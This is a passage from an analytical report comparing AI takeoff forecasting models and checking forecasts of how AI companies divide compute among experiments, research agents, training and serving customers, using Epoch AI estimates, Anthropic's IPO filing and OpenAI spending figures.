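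The model leaves out the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Partly for this reason, Lifland raises the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60% in his forecast. The switch would raise the value of agents relative to experiments, so the best split of compute might move back towards agents.

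### Could a company simply choose a better split?

A reader asked whether AI companies are short of compute for experiments. Anthropic serves millions of users while training new models, and its revenue and data centres are growing, so the reader wondered whether it could double its research compute this year if it wanted to. No one replied, but Dean's estimates of how compute is divided suggest that it could. In his figures for 2026, experiments get 6% of compute, and doubling that would take about a fifth of the compute that serves customers. At the end of 2027, experiments get 35%, and doubling that would take more than all the compute that serves customers.

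The gain would be modest. In the AI Futures Model, doubling experiment compute raises throughput by 32% at present levels of coding labour. Doubling the agents' compute as well brings the gain to about 50% if agents do all the coding (own calculation). People still did much of the coding in 2025, so the second figure is too high for a company at that time.

Another reader asked why the model doesn't have the company divide its compute optimally. Brendan Halstead, one of the developers, answered that the team hadn't had time and had expected other things to matter more. He also found it hard to define "optimal". To have the most capable model at the end of the year, a company should spend all of its compute on experiments first and then switch entirely to training, since each improvement it finds beforehand makes the training run more productive, but no company works towards a single deadline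 like that.

Halstead suggested spreading the compute used for training over the year instead. The training budget would be the company's chips, multiplied by the fraction of them in its main training system and by the fraction of the year that system spends training new models. A company that used half of its chips for a four-month run would then use a sixth of its annual compute for training (own calculation). This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the size of the run, its length and the experiments before it all affect one another.

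Halstead thought a simpler check would be easy to add. It would calculate how many chips the company would have to add to experiments to keep research going at the same speed if it lost one chip that runs agents. With an ideal split, the answer is always one, but he bet that his model would give a different number.

Dean's late-2027 shares fail the same check. With 100 times the present coding labour, a chip used to run agents is worth about 1.9 chips used for experiments, so the agents should have more. But moving to the best split would raise throughput by only about 2% (own calculation), so Halstead was probably right not to prioritise the question, at least for the split between agents and experiments. The split between research and everything else matters more, since the same formula gives a 2.4-fold gain for Dean's full set of changes.

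### One series for all compute

Kwa's simpler model for METR has eight parameters and no division of compute at all. A single series stands for the compute behind both research and training:

research output = [human labour ÷ (1 − automated fraction)]^α × compute^ζ

The term in brackets follows Amdahl's law, so people get ten times as much done once AI can do 90% of the tasks. The model is deliberately conservative in assuming that AI never does every task. Labour's weight is α divided by the sum of the two exponents, and Kwa lets it vary from 0.12 to 0.35. Dean's late-2027 split implies a weight of 0.15, near the bottom of that range.

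The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in mid-2032. Changing labour's weight relative to compute hardly moves that date, because both are growing fast (labour through automation), so research speeds up regardless of which matters more. The date depends mostly on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate further tasks.

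Kwa's numbers also suggest why a one-off change in the split has a limited effect. At the middle of his ranges, doubling experiment compute raises research output by about 60%. But output is already more than doubling every year because compute and staff are growing, so software would eventually be only about seven months further ahead than it otherwise would have been. Using the AI Futures Model's exponents with the same growth rates gives a lead of six or seven months (own calculation). Both figures leave out the way better AI speeds up research, which could lengthen the lead.

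The two models also agree fairly well on labour. A hundredfold increase in labour makes research about 2.6 times as fast at the middle of Kwa's ranges, compared with 2.1 times in the AI Futures Model (own calculation). They would differ more later, because AI can take over coding completely in the AI Futures Model, and the number of people then no longer limits coding labour.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) simplifies in the opposite direction by making experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress. It uses OpenAI's compute spending since 2018 and the company's projections to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. Because the model leaves out labour, agents would have no effect on progress in it, and moving any chip from agents to experiments would speed progress up. The model may suit a period in which people do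 most of the research, but it can't be used to work out how many chips agents should get.

### An explosion on a fixed stock of chips

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden consider a company that gets no new chips. They start from AI that can fully automate AI research and ask how far better software alone could improve it. They measure its gains as increases in the number of parallel workers. A constant split of compute between agents and experiments could make a software intelligence explosion start faster or slower, but it wouldn't determine whether progress speeds up.

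As in the takeoff forecast, that depends on whether each doubling of total research effort doubles software efficiency more than once. Davidson and Houlden estimate between 0.4 and 3.6 doublings, with a median of 1.2, and spread the probability evenly on a log scale. The chance of more than one doubling is then 58%. This table shows what different values would mean if agents' output rises in proportion to software efficiency and nothing else limits research (own calculation).

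| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter |

At the median of 1.2, the whole explosion would last eight or nine times as long as its first doubling. If a company gave its agents twice as many chips, every doubling would take half as long, but this ratio would stay the same. If agents also needed experiments, the gain from extra agents would be smaller.

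Experiments affect the results mainly through the value of 1.2, which has to measure the return to labour when experiment compute stays the same. A value taken straight from historical data would be too high because labs were also gaining chips, which is the same problem as with Aschenbrenner's estimate. Suppose 1.2 described labour and experiments growing together. The return to labour alone would then be about 0.55 if labour's weight is 0.46, as the surveys behind *AI 2027* imply, or about 0.18 with Dean's weight of 0.15 (own calculation). Progress would slow down in either case. The first value is within Forethought's range, and the second is well below it.

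Davidson and Houlden also estimate that software will become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. That would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, with effective compute for training growing about tenfold a year. They consider this a massive remaining uncertainty, since much of the estimate rests on guesses about how much more efficiently than humans AI could learn.

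AI Futures Project considers its model's ability to include growing compute an advantage over this approach. Including that growth makes little difference for the last months of *AI 2027*, because a company's stock of chips doesn't change much in a few weeks. Over several years it could decide the outcome, because an intelligence explosion that would die out on a fixed stock of chips might continue on a growing one.

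| Model | What decides the split | How the shares change | Reported effect of changing the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | A schedule | Research shares rise after the wake-up, up to a ceiling | Newer data on compute and algorithms move AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE | An optimiser | The planner chooses between training and running AI at each date | Default settings put 20% of world output into AI immediately |
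| AI Futures Model | Fixed percentages | None | About a year's delay from slower growth in compute and staff, and about another from counting experiments |
| METR's simpler model | No split | None | Labour's weight, from 0.12 to 0.35, has a modest effect |
| Forethought | Total compute stays fixed | None | Acceleration depends on the return to research effort, from 0.4 to 3.6 |

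## How AI companies have divided their compute

No AI company publishes a breakdown of its compute as detailed as the one in *AI 2027*. Outsiders have worked out partial breakdowns from leaked financial documents, disclosures of electrical power and filings for share offerings. Most of these sources give dollars or gigawatts instead of H100e, and few do more than separate the compute for serving customers from the compute for research and development. They are enough to check Dean's totals and his serving shares for 2024 to 2026, but not how he divides research compute among agents, experiments and training.

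### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI spent its 2024 compute budget, using press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, implying that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Because Epoch AI didn't know how OpenAI separates research compute from training, it combined them into a $5 billion estimate for research and development.

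Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, the ones that directly produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it assumed OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million (own calculation). For the other models, it estimated the number of operations and converted them to dollars. The final runs cost about $480 million in total, less than a tenth of the research and development total.

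The table compares these amounts with Dean's percentages for the same year (own calculation). The first column adds up to 99% because of rounding.

| Use | Epoch AI, share of spending | Dean, share of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, including monitoring in Dean's case | 26% | 35% |
| Training runs | 7% (final runs only) | 40% |
| All other research and development | 66% | 25% |

The serving figures are fairly close, although Epoch AI's 26% is uncertain. If the accounts had spread research compute over four years instead of two, serving's share would be about 20% (own calculation). The investor documents also used projections for the last quarter of 2024.

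### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

The other two rows are hard to compare because Epoch AI's category is much broader than Dean's. Dean gives research experiments 4% of OpenAI's compute, while Epoch AI's estimate leaves 66% for research and development other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists scaling experiments, synthetic data generation and basic research among the uses of that 66%, and notes that companies also train models they never release. Dean has separate rows for synthetic data and research agents. He also says most of his training compute goes towards "trying to scale to next-generation pre-training runs", which could include a lot of preparation.

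The gap of 62 percentage points breaks down like this (own calculation):

| Source of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training compute in Dean's table beyond the 7% for final runs | 33 |
| Synthetic data generation | 20 |
| Research agents | 1 |
| Dean's higher figure for serving and monitoring | 8 |

Definitions could therefore account for up to 54 of the 62 points, depending mostly on how OpenAI used the chips behind the 33 points in the first row. Dean and Epoch AI are describing the same work under different names if those chips went to trial runs and abandoned models, but they disagree about what happened if OpenAI used the chips to train the models it released.

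Dean and Epoch AI do seem to disagree about reinforcement learning. Dean's example of 100,000 H100s running for two and a half months comes to about 2 × 10^26 operations at 30% of the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI assumes that the final training of each reasoning model took at most 30% as much compute as training its base model. With GPT-4o as the base model, that is at most 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a tenth of Dean's figure (own calculation). Both could be right if OpenAI used most of the compute on attempts it didn't release.

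The forecast depends heavily on how experiments are defined. In Dean's table, compute for experiments grows 525-fold, from 10,000 H100s in 2024 to 5.25 million H100e at the end of 2027. If half of Epoch AI's 66% went to experiments in Dean's sense, OpenAI would have had about 83,000 H100s for them in 2024. Reaching 5.25 million would then take only a 63-fold increase, about the same as the growth in the company's total compute (own calculation). A third of the company's compute would already have been going to experiments, so most of the shift that Dean expects in 2027 would have happened before the scenario begins and could not explain the progress he attributes to it.

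### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent

Data from two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, can help check whether the estimate for one company was a fluke. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed what they had spent on compute for research and development. They also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs separately.

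They matched each company's spending over a year to the models it released over a year starting one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development before the release. To convert operations to dollars, they used this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's rated operations per hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves. Training a model that needs 3 × 10^24 operations takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million on chips with the H100's rated speed, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour (own calculation). Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with pre-training utilisation mostly between 15% and 35% and prices mostly between $1.50 and $3 an hour.

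| Company | Spending period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The equivalent share in Dean's table is 62% for 2024 and 59% for 2025, counting training, synthetic data, experiments and research agents as research and development (own calculation). Even MiniMax's share is well under half of that, and much of MiniMax's share comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, although Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they couldn't also subtract the research behind those models.

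Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, since its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not chips it owns. Utilisation during reinforcement learning is a weaker point in the method. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost of that stage.

They also caution that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or wait for results. Exploration therefore accounts for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending. This hardly affects a comparison with Dean, because he counts the chips assigned to each use, and companies pay for those chips even when they are idle.

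MiniMax and Z.ai used more than three-quarters of their research and development compute for something other than final training runs, even though companies behind the frontier should need less exploration because they can copy what the leaders have found to work. Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to say how the share changes with distance from the frontier. But the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai make it harder to believe that a leading company in 2024 put most of its research and development compute into the models it released.

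### Total compute is close to the forecast

Dean's totals have proved much more accurate than his training share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e of compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI started from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres' power capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It worked out which Nvidia chips OpenAI probably added each year and divided the power capacity by what each type draws. As a check, it also estimated the total from OpenAI's cloud computing spending and got 1.64 million.

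Dean's 2025 figure of 1 million is an average for the year, while Epoch AI's figures are for the end of each year. The table below shows Epoch AI's figures converted to yearly averages, assuming steady exponential growth within each year (own calculation).

| Year | Dean's average (H100e) | Epoch AI, end of year (H100e) | Average implied by Epoch AI's figures (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 386,000 | 214,000 |
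| 2025 | 1 million | 1.74 million | 900,000 |
| 2026 | 4 million | 7 million, if compute quadruples again | 3.8 million |

The last row depends on a projection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Newer chips also do more computation with the same power, so Epoch AI takes the forecasts to suggest about another fourfold increase in compute.

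OpenAI is paying more for this compute than Dean expected. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Dean's two figures for that year are $30 billion and $40 billion. With an average of 3.8 million H100e, $50 billion comes to about $13,000 per H100e for the year, compared with $7,500 to $10,000 in Dean's forecast (own calculation). Epoch AI reports that the price of renting chips rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026.

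OpenAI may also not have had the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval from 1 million to 2.5 million, and that Anthropic had 1.19 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute at the current rate indefinitely. Together they used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, and within five years they use about 80% of the total. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's chip supply, and they would have to choose more directly between using chips for research and using them to serve customers.

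### OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions

Dean puts serving's share of compute at 33% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. At OpenAI, serving's share rose instead. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, and according to Epoch AI, roughly half of that went to research and development. If the rest went to serving, serving's share almost doubled from 26% in 2024, because spending on serving grew about 4.5-fold while spending on research and development grew only 1.6-fold (own calculation).

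Anthropic's accounts show the reverse. In October 2026, the company filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The breakdown below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last two rows are Tom's Hardware's own estimates, and their percentages were calculated for this report.

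| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Serving free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Dean counts free users under serving, so the comparable figure for Anthropic is at most 34%, against his forecast of 28% for 2026. That is close for a forecast he labelled a best guess, though he based it on a different company. Anthropic's spending on compute for paying customers more than doubled while its share fell, so customers didn't lose any compute. Dean forecasts the same combination for most of the period up to 2027. At least 71 cents of every extra dollar Anthropic spent on compute went to training, research and internal use (own calculation).

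The two companies moved in opposite directions, so there is no industry trend towards research for the forecast to extend. The change at Anthropic isn't clear evidence that it chose to favour research, either. Anthropic bought its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and its compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". It had also made its models cheaper to run, so each chip could handle more customer use. Revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold.

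Anthropic's computing contracts could shift the split further. Tom's Hardware puts the deals named in the filing at about $800 billion in total, and several require Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. If sales fall short, the company will have paid for chips that its customers don't need, and it could use them for research at little extra cost. Research's share would then rise because the company had overestimated sales, but the accounts would look the same as if it had deliberately moved computing power to research, as in *AI 2027*.

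### What the customers' chips earn

The filing also gives real figures for the revenue at stake when a company decides whether to take compute from customers, as OpenBrain must in the story. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers. That is $6.84 of revenue for each dollar of serving compute, up from $1.14 a year earlier (own calculation). Dean's projections imply that OpenBrain would give up seven or eight dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute it took from customers in 2027, so Anthropic came close to that ratio a year before OpenBrain does.

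Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could have sold more by giving customers a larger share of its compute. Moving a tenth of its training, research and internal compute to paying customers would have raised revenue for the half-year by about $4 billion, if that compute had earned the average return (own calculation).

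This is an upper estimate because the customers Anthropic couldn't serve may be willing to pay less than average, some research chips may be unsuitable for serving, and cloud companies that resell its models would take a cut of the extra revenue. Still, Anthropic kept at least two-thirds of its compute away from customers when each dollar of compute used to serve them was earning nearly seven dollars. The company gave up little revenue only if its research chips would have earned far less than that average by serving customers. This makes it more plausible that a leading company would sacrifice sales for research, which is one of the less familiar assumptions in *AI 2027*.

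### Demand is outgrowing supply

Pressure from customers will probably increase. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. To measure supply, Epoch AI imagined running one open model, Kimi K2.6, on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. It estimated how long each chip would spend calculating and moving data, then adjusted these estimates to fit 111 real tests.

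The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read for each request.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Worldwide output (tokens a second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Agents that write software typically make long requests, so the work closest to automated research is also the work for which chips are scarcest, including inside an AI company. To calculate how many research agents a company could run, Dean assumes 20,000 tokens of text for each, which is near the middle row.

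Epoch AI estimated demand by supposing that every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Meta or Apple reportedly do, which gives 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Demand at the top of that range would overtake the supply in the middle row in less than five months, and demand at the bottom would do so in about three years (own calculation). The estimate is rough because nobody knows how large the models serving today's demand are, and small models are improving quickly enough to take over some of the work.

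Anthropic has responded by lowering customers' usage limits at peak hours and rewarding use at other times. Some developers see the rate limits and the blocking of third-party tools as signs of a shortage, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Limits that apply only at peak hours suggest that the shortage comes and goes during the day. Research agents can wait, so a company could run many of them at night on the chips that serve customers. Compute used this way would be hard to classify as either serving or research, and Dean's table has no row for it.

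### Chips that a developer can't reassign

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over the chips that serve these customers, in which case it can't use them for research.

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI didn't pay for, and this compute comes on top of OpenAI's own 1.74 million H100e. Epoch AI puts it at up to about 25% of OpenAI's fleet, or 435,000 H100e. If half of OpenAI's fleet served customers at the end of 2025, then OpenAI couldn't have redirected up to about a third of all the compute serving its models to research (own calculation). OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's services until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and has received none since.

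Anthropic pays for the chips on which its cloud partners serve its models, so those chips appear in its accounts. Epoch AI estimates that they made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and generated 20 to 25% of its revenue from running models. If partners' platforms also accounted for 20 to 25% of serving compute in 2026, five to seven of the 27 percentage points for serving in the filing would be difficult to reassign (own calculation). A forecast that moves the whole serving share to research overstates how much compute the developer could reassign on short notice.

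Google, by contrast, owns its chips and also uses them for other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and that a little under half went to DeepMind and its models. Google could in principle double DeepMind's compute without taking any from people who use its AI models, but it has promised much of the remaining compute to cloud customers and uses other chips for profitable services such as advertising. Meta also divides its chips about evenly between its AI lab and its older businesses, mainly the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Dean's table of six uses leaves out these other businesses, so it fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than it fits Google or Meta.

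### How much compute research agents use

None of these accounts has a separate line for research agents. Anthropic's filing combines internal use of its models with training and research, and the company doesn't disclose the split. If research agents had used Dean's figure of 4% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, they would have cost about $360 million, or 6% of that combined category (own calculation). An outsider couldn't detect this use or tell whether it was 1%, 4% or 10% of compute.

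OpenAI's figures for August 2026 allow a rough estimate. At $940 of inference per researcher per day, valued at customer prices, 3,000 researchers (an illustrative number) would use about $1 billion a year, or 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute. If OpenAI's costs are half its prices, the share is 1%. To reach Dean's 4% at customer prices, OpenAI would need about 5,800 researchers at the same usage (own calculation). The estimate excludes agents working for anyone outside the research organisation, and it could soon be out of date because OpenAI's internal use of coding agents has been growing fast.

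The number of agents at work is a poor guide to their share of compute, because an agent may run several copies of a model at once, read long documents or use a large model. On the half-price assumption, the roughly 3,100 agents working for those 3,000 researchers would use about 39,000 H100e, or 12 to 13 each. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, each copy has little more than one H100e (own calculation).

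Companies' ambitions for these agents are much larger than their current use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves itself, the core of its business plan. He writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* described the gains from companies running their own AI on research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though Epoch AI expected that to change within a few years. It also found that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, so a company that wanted many more agents could take chips from experiments before taking any from customers.
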